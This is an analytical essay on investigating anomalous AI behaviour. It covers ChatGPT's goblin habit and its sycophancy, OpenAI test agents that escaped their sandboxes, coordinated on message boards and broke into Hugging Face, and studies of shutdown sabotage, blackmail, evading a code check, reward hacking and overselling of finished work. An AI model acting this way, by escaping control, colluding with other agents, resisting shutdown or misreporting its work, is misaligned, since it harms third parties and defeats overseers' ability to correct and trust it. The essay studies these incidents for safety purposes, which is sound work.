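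OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it found the cause only after GPT-5.4 came out, when GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex.

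As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* prints the instruction, which hides the habit without removing what the model learned. Filtering the data works only for habits that can be identified by particular words. If the Nerdy reward had also favoured overconfident answers, no list of words would have caught them.

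### Harmful anomalies and revealing ones

OpenAI set the goblins aside because they did no harm. That was a reasonable judgement about the goblins, but it left their cause unexplained. How much an anomaly reveals depends on how hard it is to explain without a fault somewhere, not on how much harm it does. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for goblins, and most users had no reason to want them, so a sharp and lasting rise in mentions of them was hard to explain if training was working as intended. The word was also easy to count and trace, so the goblins happened to help OpenAI find the fault.

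The flattery was far more harmful than the goblins, but its cause was less surprising. A researcher had warned in 2021 that AI systems might learn to pursue human approval at the expense of everything else, and OpenAI had just started rewarding approval more directly. The episode mainly revealed a gap in OpenAI's tests.

In the rule that an inquiry is worthwhile when p > C/L, L should therefore include the loss from any underlying fault the inquiry would catch. For the goblins, L is tiny if it covers only an irritating word, but larger if it also covers a reward that favours something nobody chose and a process that copies the result into later models.

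Such faults can do damage without showing up in general tests. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers built biases into a reward, including one in favour of particular words. As training went on, the biased reward kept rising while an unbiased score levelled off or fell. Yet some of the affected models lost little on Arena-Hard, a general test of chatbots. The researchers suspect that the test's AI judge also favoured the habits these models had learned. OpenAI did not report any loss of quality alongside the goblins, and there may have been none, but good general scores would not have been enough to rule it out.

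### What an early inquiry would have cost

Before the April update, OpenAI could have asked its testers for the conversations that bothered them and turned those into a test. It could have given HH and several older versions the same bad business plans and false beliefs, then had people judge the answers without knowing which version wrote them. This would probably have delayed the update by about a few days. Thacker, an outsider, published a test of this kind in *Introducing the Glazing Score* (2025) on 30 April, five days after the release. He already knew what to look for. OpenAI's testers did too if the Times is right about their discussions, but much less so if they only vaguely disliked the tone.

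A quick test might also have missed the problem. One of the four sycophancy tests in syco-bench measures whether a model sides with the user in an argument, and another measures whether it plays along with delusions. The four results are generally only weakly related, so a model could pass one test and fail another. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agrees that the company should have had sycophancy tests but asks what they would have shown.

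Even so, the inquiry was clearly worth the delay, which would have put off some modest improvements by a few days. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and in the illustrative calculation above, the chance of a serious fault was at least 14% after the testers' complaint, whichever fault they suspected. The few days of flattery also forced OpenAI into an emergency rollback and embarrassed it publicly.

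It is harder to say how much harm an inquiry would have prevented. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, but HH was in use for only a few days and the newspaper does not attribute the cases to it. An inquiry limited to the difference between HH and GG would have prevented only HH's extra flattery. One that also compared GG with older versions could have done more good, because GG became the default again after the rollback and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August.

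The first step with the goblins would have taken even less work, since someone with access to the data could probably have sorted the November mentions by personality in a few hours. If the Nerdy personality already stood out, OpenAI could then have spent a few days comparing rewards, as it eventually did. It might have cleaned up its data before GPT-5.5 started training, though it has not published when that training began. Instead it retired a personality, searched and filtered its training data, and released GPT-5.5 with the habit still in place.

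Spending a week on each of a chatbot's verbal tics would waste a great deal of time, since there are many and most may have dull explanations. The goblins are a selected example, because nobody would remember them if the investigation had found nothing. But sorting a word's uses by personality, model version and type of task is simple enough to automate for every word that suddenly becomes common. Staff then need to investigate only the words whose uses are unevenly spread. OpenAI says that the goblin investigation produced new tools for auditing its models' behaviour.

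*'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes how, in September 2026, OpenAI also began to publish reports of odd behaviour sooner, even if it had not fully explained or fixed the behaviour. If OpenAI had reported in November 2025 that mentions of goblins had nearly tripled, it would have risked little more than some jokes, and users of the Nerdy personality might have told it where to look for the cause.

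## The warnings before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

The goblins did little harm, but in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI ran them in *sandboxes*, isolated computers that were supposed to have no internet access, and had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. In its technical report, published on 26 August, OpenAI attributes most of this to a research model it never meant to release. Its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

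OpenAI's staff had noticed related behaviour three times in the previous seven weeks. The table separates what they knew at each point from what investigators worked out afterwards.

| Date | What staff knew at the time | What investigators found later |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. | Agents had been leaving one another notes since 12 May. |
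| 27 June | Responders knew that agents in an ExploitGym run were scanning the network and exchanging messages. | Agents had gained administrator access to a shared server the day before. |
| 4 to 7 July | Responders knew that agents had taken over the server. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board. | Agents had been using the board to share passwords and ways of getting online. |
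| 8 to 13 July | OpenAI reports no alert. | Agents built a new message board, and hundreds joined the attack on Hugging Face. |
| 19 and 20 July | An alert led responders to files containing Hugging Face passwords. | The activity that set off the alert was separate from the Hugging Face attack. |

### Notes between agents

The behaviour began in training, on tasks that the agents had no proper way to complete. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents that it could not open. During a long search for a workaround, it left a file on the server that supplied agents with software packages. On 12 May another agent needed a missing file and left a note on the same server, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found the notes and added their own, although OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone.

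Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using this message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was, how it explained what it saw or whom it told. In OpenAI's own account, the only decision to let the evaluation run despite known escapes came a month later. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives the impression that OpenAI had already seen the escapes in late May and knowingly let the evaluation run.

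A good explanation had to cover both the setup fault that let agents in separate sandboxes read one another's notes and the agents' choice to use those notes to get round the limits of their tasks, which suggested a tendency in the model. In the worked example of the deleted folder, a setup fault and a wrong picture of the model were competing explanations. Here both were present, so finding the fault did not rule out the tendency.

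Waiting was also risky because this was happening during training. A faulty training run can change the model itself, not just give a misleading score as a faulty test would. Some agents earned rewards for solving tasks in ways OpenAI had not intended, which made them more likely to do so again.

Two employees had meanwhile raised a more general concern. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that they emailed top executives to say OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no new security measures. They were warning that OpenAI might fail to notice an anomaly, rather than reporting one.

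### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about scanning on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". On 27 June the responders noticed the sign and correctly identified what the agents were doing, but let the agents continue.

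OpenAI gives no reason for the advice, but a plausible one is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so signs of an attack looked normal once responders had traced them to the test. That would explain the scanning reasonably well, but not why agents that should have been isolated were exchanging messages, or why they were using OpenAI's own server instead of attacking the program they had been given. The messages were therefore much stronger evidence of a problem than the scanning that set off the alert.

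The responders may not have known that agents had gained administrator access the previous day, which would have made the possible loss look smaller than it was. But stopping the run would only have delayed a test, and it would have given them time to check what else the agents had reached. Instead, the agents kept their access for another week.

### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the package server made it fail. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes, which showed that agents had taken control of the server. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' passwords, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control and reported the flaw to the software's maker. They then rebuilt the server. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

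The staff treated the episode as a security flaw in a piece of software. The flaw was real, and they fixed it, but it didn't explain why the agents had wanted control of the server or what they had been telling one another. Rebuilding the server also erased the message board, a loss that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as a side effect.

OpenAI says the existence of the board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response. Yet its responders had identified the board eight days before they opened the July inquiry, and another team had seen it in May. Fortune (2026), citing an August talk by OpenAI executives, reported that the company had discovered the messages and shut the operation down in early July. Both accounts could be true if the staff examining the server saw the messages but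 the leaders either did not hear about them or did not grasp their importance.

This differs from the normalization of deviance at NASA, where the same reviewers gradually got used to burnt seals. OpenAI's leaders apparently never saw the earlier observations. A single record of unexplained agent behaviour that anyone opening a new incident had to read would have helped more than a stricter attitude to risk.

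The restart was also a good test of the security explanation, although nobody seems to have treated it as one. If the flaw had been the whole problem, the agents should have stayed offline after the repair, but if the models tended to look for ways out whenever they got stuck, they would find another. An agent reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and agents were leaving messages on the rebuilt server that afternoon. The research model had been in training while the first board existed, so erasing the messages did not remove what it had learned.

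*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that 53 agents posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours of the busiest board. Somebody counting new entries on the server could have noticed this new activity two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. After a repair, overseers should write down what they would expect to see if the repair had failed, and then look for it.

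Mowshowitz, in *What Happened*, calls the decision to let the models carry on "utterly insane". That is too harsh on leaders who knew only about a software flaw that their staff had fixed. It is easier to defend as a criticism of the company as a whole, which already had information showing that the restart was dangerous. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but the June messages were recognisably strange at the time.

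### Connecting the two incidents

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and, according to The Decoder, blamed an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Anyone who knew about the May and June observations would have had a reason to check whether the agents were OpenAI's.

On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity involving the package server. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs, but they did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these passwords while responding to the attack, and that its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's server. The match was convincing because the two companies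 had reached it from separate records. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI found out when it did partly by luck. The alert came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Without that second attack, OpenAI might have had to wait for Hugging Face to trace the server address.

Even then, OpenAI at first saw the incident mainly as a security problem, as it acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. By then it had shut down the research model, started rebuilding its compromised systems and delayed its most advanced training runs. Stopping one evaluation in June would have been far less disruptive than these measures.

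OpenAI now checks agents' chains of thought during training and testing, and expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that seems to have applied on 27 June. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may somewhat overstate how well the monitoring would catch the next incident, because OpenAI improved it knowing what had happened in this one.

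### "An outlier scenario"

OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as misaligned behaviour "in an outlier scenario" with a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". It names three events: ExploitGym contained impossible tasks, the models kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goals.

The setting clearly affected the agents' behaviour. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that one had solved. Agents given more room to reason were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI later tested how readily its models would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that giving them the instructions and software it uses in its commercial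 products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

But none of the three conditions was rare at OpenAI. The agents in May had also faced tasks they could not complete, and OpenAI says it is difficult to ensure that every training task is solvable. The company had trained the research model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving notes for one another for two months.

The three conditions were not independent either. Suppose each occurs in one run in ten. If they were independent, all three would coincide in one run in 1,000. But if an impossible task makes an agent keep trying, and an agent that keeps trying looks for help, all three would coincide in nearly one run in ten.

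OpenAI's own review of the training runs is the best evidence against calling the behaviour an outlier, because it shows a trend that began before July, which a coincidence that month can't explain. OpenAI searched the models' reasoning and found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also increased. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

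The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. OpenAI tuned its search to find the kinds of behaviour seen in July, so the search may have recognised cheating from late in training more reliably than earlier forms. Staff did not have these results at the time, so the results are evidence about the cause but not about what anyone ignored.

On 26 May, in an unrelated piece of research, agents used Hugging Face passwords they had found on the internet to create a repository on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence of a connection with the July attack. If that is right, agents misused other people's Hugging Face accounts on two separate occasions, which makes the July behaviour look less unusual. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes another group of OpenAI's agents that took over a wiki earlier in the year and used it as a message board.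 OpenAI confirmed that case only after Reuters reported it.

The July attack was more serious than anything else OpenAI has found from its models, but the behaviour behind it was not unusual. OpenAI comes close to accepting this when it calls the incident a "warning shot", which implies that something similar could happen again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company still treats the problem as mostly prosaic and that its report includes none of its employees' reasoning. The second complaint matters more here, because without that reasoning outsiders can't tell whether the responders in June misjudged the evidence or followed a rule to let tests continue.

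### The outside inquiry

OpenAI invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% used the message board. But of 533 agents that were already active there before the attack, more than 90% took part. As with the model that deletes files only when a disk is full, the behaviour looks rare across all runs but is close to certain once the trigger is present. A test that ran each agent alone would probably have missed it.

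The agents were mostly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. They had found a way to generate correct answers without doing the tasks, but wrongly expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version did not check for this. Many recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server", and at least one other refused to take part. An innocent misunderstanding of the rules is therefore unlikely to explain what most of them did.

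The inquiry was too narrow to settle whether the incident was an outlier. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the three investigators read came from 7 July or later. They saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the May events, the company's response, the behaviour's origins in training and whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern. However, researchers at OpenAI told them that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

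The investigators had six days at OpenAI, four more than first planned, to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to do much of the reading. It made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and could have misled the investigators without their noticing. At least 96 transcripts also contained false outputs that agents had planted, though the false outputs the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

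The number of agents on the board is more reliable than the account of their motives. The investigators traced a random sample of messages to their senders and concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts captured only a little over 90% of that activity because many had gaps. An AI sorted the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. The investigators did not have time to check that sorting closely. They also could not rerun the research model under different conditions, because OpenAI had locked it away.

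### Anthropic's re-creation

In September 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment that did vary the model while keeping the situation similar. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack and made the security flaws easy to exploit, so that the experiment would measure willingness more than skill. Each model received a task whose answer it could get only by attacking a simulated Hugging Face, and it could find a message board where other agents had left instructions for the attack.

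None of Anthropic's eight production models attacked. The company also tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in settings that encouraged reward hacking, or cheating for a high score. That version attacked in 38% of runs (error range roughly 26% to 52%).

The ordinary Opus 4.8 was among the eight models that never attacked, so the difference is good evidence that training a model to cheat can make it willing to break into another company's systems. It also weakens the explanation based on circumstances alone, because an impossible task and a board full of instructions were not enough to make the production models attack in this simulation.

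The zeros are less reassuring than they look. The error range for the altered model suggests about 50 runs. If Anthropic also ran each of the other models 50 times, then by the rule of three, any one of them could still have an attack rate of up to about 6%. Even at a rate of 1%, about 100 of 10,000 agents would attack, and a single successful one can show the rest what to do on a shared message board. Anthropic's models read notes prepared in advance rather than interacting with a thousand other agents that could answer questions and press them to help. They may also have behaved differently because they recognised that they were in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, which was involved in one of Anthropic's own break-ins, scored zero here but often took harmful actions in another of the company's simulations.

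The experiment can't show that reward hacking caused the attack by OpenAI's models. Anthropic chose how strongly to encourage cheating in the altered Claude, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how that compares with what the research model learned. OpenAI had also trained some of its models to work together, which may have made them quicker to trust messages from other agents.

If OpenAI still has versions of the research model saved at different stages of training, it could test the cause more directly by running them in the same sealed simulation, with and without the message board. More frequent attacks by the later versions would suggest that training contributed to the behaviour. If every version attacked only when the board was present, that would suggest the board played a larger part. Testing another version, trained without rewards for cheating, would help separate the effect of those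 rewards from that of everything else the model learned.

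## Testing innocent explanations for alarming behaviour

Rerunning a model while changing one part of its situation is also central to *model forensics*, the name some AI safety researchers gave in 2026 to investigating why a model took a bad action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, a post that argues for this work, describes a hypothetical company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was only trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. But if it was trying to avoid monitoring, it would probably get round the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive protection.

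The post calls a bad action *misalignment* if the system knew the action went against what the user intended and took it anyway, and a *mistake* if the system caused harm without realising it. Either can surprise an overseer, so a verdict of "mistake" doesn't mean the overseer's picture of the model was right. If the model misread its instructions in a way the overseer never expected, the overseer still has to revise that picture.

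### Three ways to look for a motive

Investigators usually begin by reading the chain of thought, because it can suggest explanations they would not have thought of. But the reasons a model gives can mislead. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client was using its product to track an ethnic minority in Myanmar, and Kimi added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. When it had to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors in all of these runs and ethics in 84%. Yet removing the ethical problem from the files cut the warning rate to 35%, while stating that investors faced no risk cut it only to 54%.

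The second tool, *resampling*, means restarting a model from a chosen point in a recorded session, often after editing the record. Aditya and Gerson used it on DeepSeek's R1 model, which took a maths test and found a note from a supposed earlier copy of itself. The note said that the copy had made the questions too easy so that nobody could properly assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. When asked afterwards whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 answered "no" in 46.9% of runs. R1 often reasoned that it should be consistent with the earlier copy. When the investigators resampled sentences about the earlier copy until R1 wrote something else, the rate of deception fell to 33.0%.

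The third tool is to change one feature of the situation and leave the rest alone. When the note came from a human whistleblower instead of an earlier copy, R1 deceived in only 7.4% of runs, a drop of about 40 percentage points, compared with 14 for resampling. The sentences about the earlier copy therefore seem to account for only part of the effect of changing the source. The rest of the effect may not have shown up in R1's written reasoning, or may have come through sentences that the resampling missed.

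Changing one feature at a time can also miss a cause when other causes mask its effect. Moving the surveillance from Myanmar to Sweden barely affected how often Kimi warned investors (65% to 59%). After Aditya and Gerson removed several other reasons to object, the same move cut the rate from 19% to 3%.

### Models that disabled their own shutdown

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) that some models disabled a mechanism meant to shut them down. Each model had to solve simple maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, a message announced that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, which let it finish the problems. Palisade then told the models to allow themselves to be shut down. Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the program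 in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

One possible explanation was a drive to survive. Another was that the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and could not tell which instruction took priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, tested this at Google DeepMind in a similar environment, running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of five conditions.

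| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of the shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to comply with a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that the shutdown takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but also told that a newer model will replace it and that it will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

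The first two figures make Gemini look worse than it did in Palisade's test because Rajamanoharan and Nanda used a stricter measure. They counted Gemini as failing to comply unless it immediately requested the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. The failures therefore include attempts to save answers or look at a file, as well as real sabotage.

The last two rows are the best evidence against a survival drive. A model trying to survive should have resisted more when it faced being wiped, and should have resisted whether or not it had finished its maths, but Gemini did neither. Its chain of thought is also evidence against one. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance instruction, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress. In 89% of these cases, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

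The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a one-week project in which one person, working in their spare time, repeated part of the work with Palisade's own code. With Palisade's instructions, o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, and with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's it never did.

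But the third condition changed two things at once, since Gemini was told both that the shutdown had priority and that it should comply by requesting another problem. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, credits the explanation of how to comply, while Rajamanoharan and Nanda mainly credit the clearer priority. Testing each change separately would have shown which mattered.

### Palisade's reply

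Palisade's researchers largely accept that the models were trying to finish their task, and one of them wrote below their original post that a survival drive was mostly not a good explanation. But they object to the idea that unclear instructions explain everything. In their follow-up tests, OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs despite instructions to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". Moving the instruction into the system prompt, which OpenAI trains its models to prioritize over the user's message, made sabotage more common. If the models had just been unsure which instruction had priority, sabotage should have become less common.

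Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified wording in their own environment and found that it worked less well than theirs, which they took as further evidence that the models are very sensitive to wording. Palisade's researchers replied that anyone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour. A long enough search can also find a prompt that produces almost any behaviour, so it matters how many prompts each team tried.

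A later Palisade study covered thirteen models. According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to comply. Adding one to the user's message reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs when told that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Thorstad reads the results as mostly a problem with Grok 4. That is fair for the runs with clear instructions, but o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in at least 88% of runs without an instruction to comply.

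The deeper disagreement is about how worrying the behaviour would be if the models only wanted to finish their maths. A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post argued that reasoning from a task to avoiding shutdown is exactly what worries people, because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off. A capable system could reason this way separately for each task, without any lasting wish to survive. One of the investigators answered that a model which adopts whatever goal it receives is much safer than one with a goal of its own, because its users can add a rule that shutdown always comes first.

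The experiment supports the investigator's view for the models tested, which obeyed such a rule when it was stated clearly. It can't show that users will think of every rule they need. Rajamanoharan and Nanda call the result evidence of accident risk and don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere.

### Kimi's unfixed errors

In the shutdown investigation, a change of wording removed the behaviour. A case in the model forensics post shows what investigators can do when the instructions are already clear. Kimi K2 Thinking, another Kimi model, was asked to make small improvements to a software library, including adding a check that looks for a common kind of programming error before anyone saves a change to the project's official record. The library already contained many such errors, so the new check blocked Kimi's own changes. Kimi could either fix all the errors or break its instructions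 by getting round the check. It got round the check in 13% of runs.

Kimi's chain of thought often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, or that its own approach was more proper than the user's. The investigators first asked whether Kimi was really avoiding effort, then whether it knew the user would disapprove. For each explanation, they worked out what else should happen if it were true.

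| Explanation | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi avoids work | With fewer errors to fix, it should get round the check less often | The rate fell smoothly |
| Kimi wrongly thinks it should leave the errors alone | Asked about the situation in the third person, it should sometimes advise against fixing them | It never did |
| Kimi knows that the user would disapprove | After getting round the check, it should more often choose a narrow review that would miss this | It never did |

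The investigators concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They added that they could easily be wrong. *Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the case, reports that complications limited their confidence in the conclusion about misalignment. Kimi might have recognised the choice of review as a test, failed to understand it, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it.

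The last possibility is a serious weakness. Under the post's definition, misalignment requires only that a model knows it is going against the user's intention. A model that openly disobeys meets this definition but has no reason to seek a lenient review. The review test can therefore detect concealment but could miss open disobedience, and the remark that Kimi's approach was "more proper than the user's" sounds more like open disobedience.

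Finding nothing proves little, as with the clean second batch in the deleted-folder example. If an overseer thought there was a 20% chance that Kimi was knowingly disobeying, and that the review test would miss half of such cases, a clean result would lower that chance only to 11%.

### Does a harmless cause make the behaviour harmless?

The post lists ten alarming cases, including the shutdown experiment and one concerning blackmail, and argues that closer study has mostly revealed harmless causes. In the best-known staged test of blackmail, as Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose the affair. The post summarises an experiment in which Hopman and colleagues studied such threats. Claude Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs when the prompt told it to analyse what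 its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and in 18% of runs without that instruction.

The instruction clearly accounts for much of the blackmail, but a model that blackmails somebody in nearly one run in five without it is still dangerous. A comment on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post quotes an Anthropic report that most models it tested still blackmailed someone when they had no explicit goal and their only conflict with the company was the threat of replacement.

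Nearly everything a language model does depends on its prompt, so showing that a behaviour depends on the prompt does not show that it is harmless. In the earlier example, a model always deletes a file when a task mentions a full disk. Removing those words would stop the deletions and identify the trigger, but the model would still delete files the next time a disk filled up.

What the investigators changed therefore matters more than how far the misbehaviour rate fell. If a model stops misbehaving once someone explains what the user wants, as in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiment, it probably misunderstood. If it stops once someone removes a temptation or a nudge, as in the blackmail test, the result is little evidence of whether it knew the action was wrong.

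Some of the other "benign" causes are also questionable. In one case, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview had used methods its users would not endorse because its drive to complete their goals outweighed the risks. If Claude knew that the users would object, this is misalignment by the post's definition. In another case, Gemini models recognised that a test was designed to detect a particular bad action and deliberately took it. A model that misbehaves because it believes nothing is at stake will do real harm when that belief is wrong.

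The ten cases can't show how often alarming behaviour has a harmless cause, because they were chosen for the post to illustrate that it can. At least five come from Anthropic or Google DeepMind staff studying their own companies' models, and those companies have an interest in the answer. Most of the cases come from artificial tests. More generally, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, many of the most worrying examples are stress tests, in which researchers deliberately add conflicting instructions or threats of shutdown. Such tests attract follow-up studies because they are dramatic, and their instructions are often confusing because the tests are designed to create a conflict. Harmless explanations may therefore be more common for these tests than for incidents in real use.

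In some cases, including the attack on Hugging Face, the behaviour looked less like an innocent mistake the more closely investigators studied it. Anthropic has also published case studies from 2026 of simulations in which models may act on their own motives against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model.

A fairer estimate would need a sample of incidents chosen before anyone knew their causes. This may be becoming practical. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) shows that experiments which change a model's situation and compare the results can produce large amounts of data on the causes of its behaviour. Overseers could run such experiments on randomly chosen flags from a monitor, including dull ones.

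### Why motives are hard to establish

Even with a well-chosen sample, investigators would still face the main difficulty, that many motives can produce the same action. This resembles the Duhem–Quine problem, with motives in place of assumptions. In the post's first case, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results when the real ones contained false, damaging claims about Anthropic. This looked like deception to protect the company, but closer study suggested that Claude thought the results were a *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. Investigators who had listed only human motives would probably have missed this explanation.

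Models may also notice that they are being tested. Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that finds its surroundings artificial from one that works out what the test measures and adjusts its behaviour to suit. They suspect Kimi K2.5 of only the first, because it behaved almost identically whether or not its reasoning mentioned a test. That comparison would miss a model that recognised the test without writing it down, which a model trying to appear harmless would have good reason to do.

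Looking for a single motive may not make sense. The model forensics post warns that one part of a model may drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that models given narrow extra training contradict themselves when researchers resample their answers. One answer from a model trained on reward hacking claimed that it aimed to assert dominance and gain control. Another denied having any hidden goals, then mentioned a secret procedure for deciding what to reveal. An investigator who read only one of these answers would have been much too certain about the model's motives.

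The post deals with this by treating a motive as any simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations. "Kimi avoids work" then means that Kimi takes shortcuts more often when a task is longer, whatever is happening inside it. This makes claims about motives testable, but investigators can't establish a motive from a single incident. They need to rerun the incident, so companies have to save the full session record and a copy of the files the model was using. Anthropic later resampled its models' break-ins in this way.

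Innocent explanations will also become less reassuring as models improve. A capable model that intended harm would probably choose actions it could pass off as mistakes, so a plausible innocent explanation would be available whether or not the model was innocent.

### Careless work in everyday use

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, thinks overseers can find misalignment without dramatic incidents. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he describes months-old models, mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, that exaggerated what they had done, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks, they often cheated without making this clear. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment, it often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its report. He would consider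 a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest.

Greenblatt suspects that training has rewarded work that looks good on tasks where quality is hard to check. He calls the result misalignment because of how the models behave, although he does not think they are deliberately sabotaging his work. Model forensics, by contrast, reserves the word for a model that knows it is acting against the user's wishes.

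Greenblatt's observations offer some evidence that the models do know their work is incomplete. When he asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not. They may have worked this out only when he asked, but they clearly had access to the information. They were also most likely to skip parts that were difficult and whose absence was not immediately obvious. A lack of skill would explain why they skipped difficult parts, but not why they favoured omissions that a user might miss. He did not measure these two effects separately, so this pattern is only a promising clue.

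The model forensics post says that when a model oversells its work, it may be impossible to classify the behaviour from a single run. It suggests varying the difficulty of the task, the amount of oversight and the model's own interests, and counting how often the model oversells under each condition. If overselling became more common when nobody was likely to check, incompetence would be a poor explanation.

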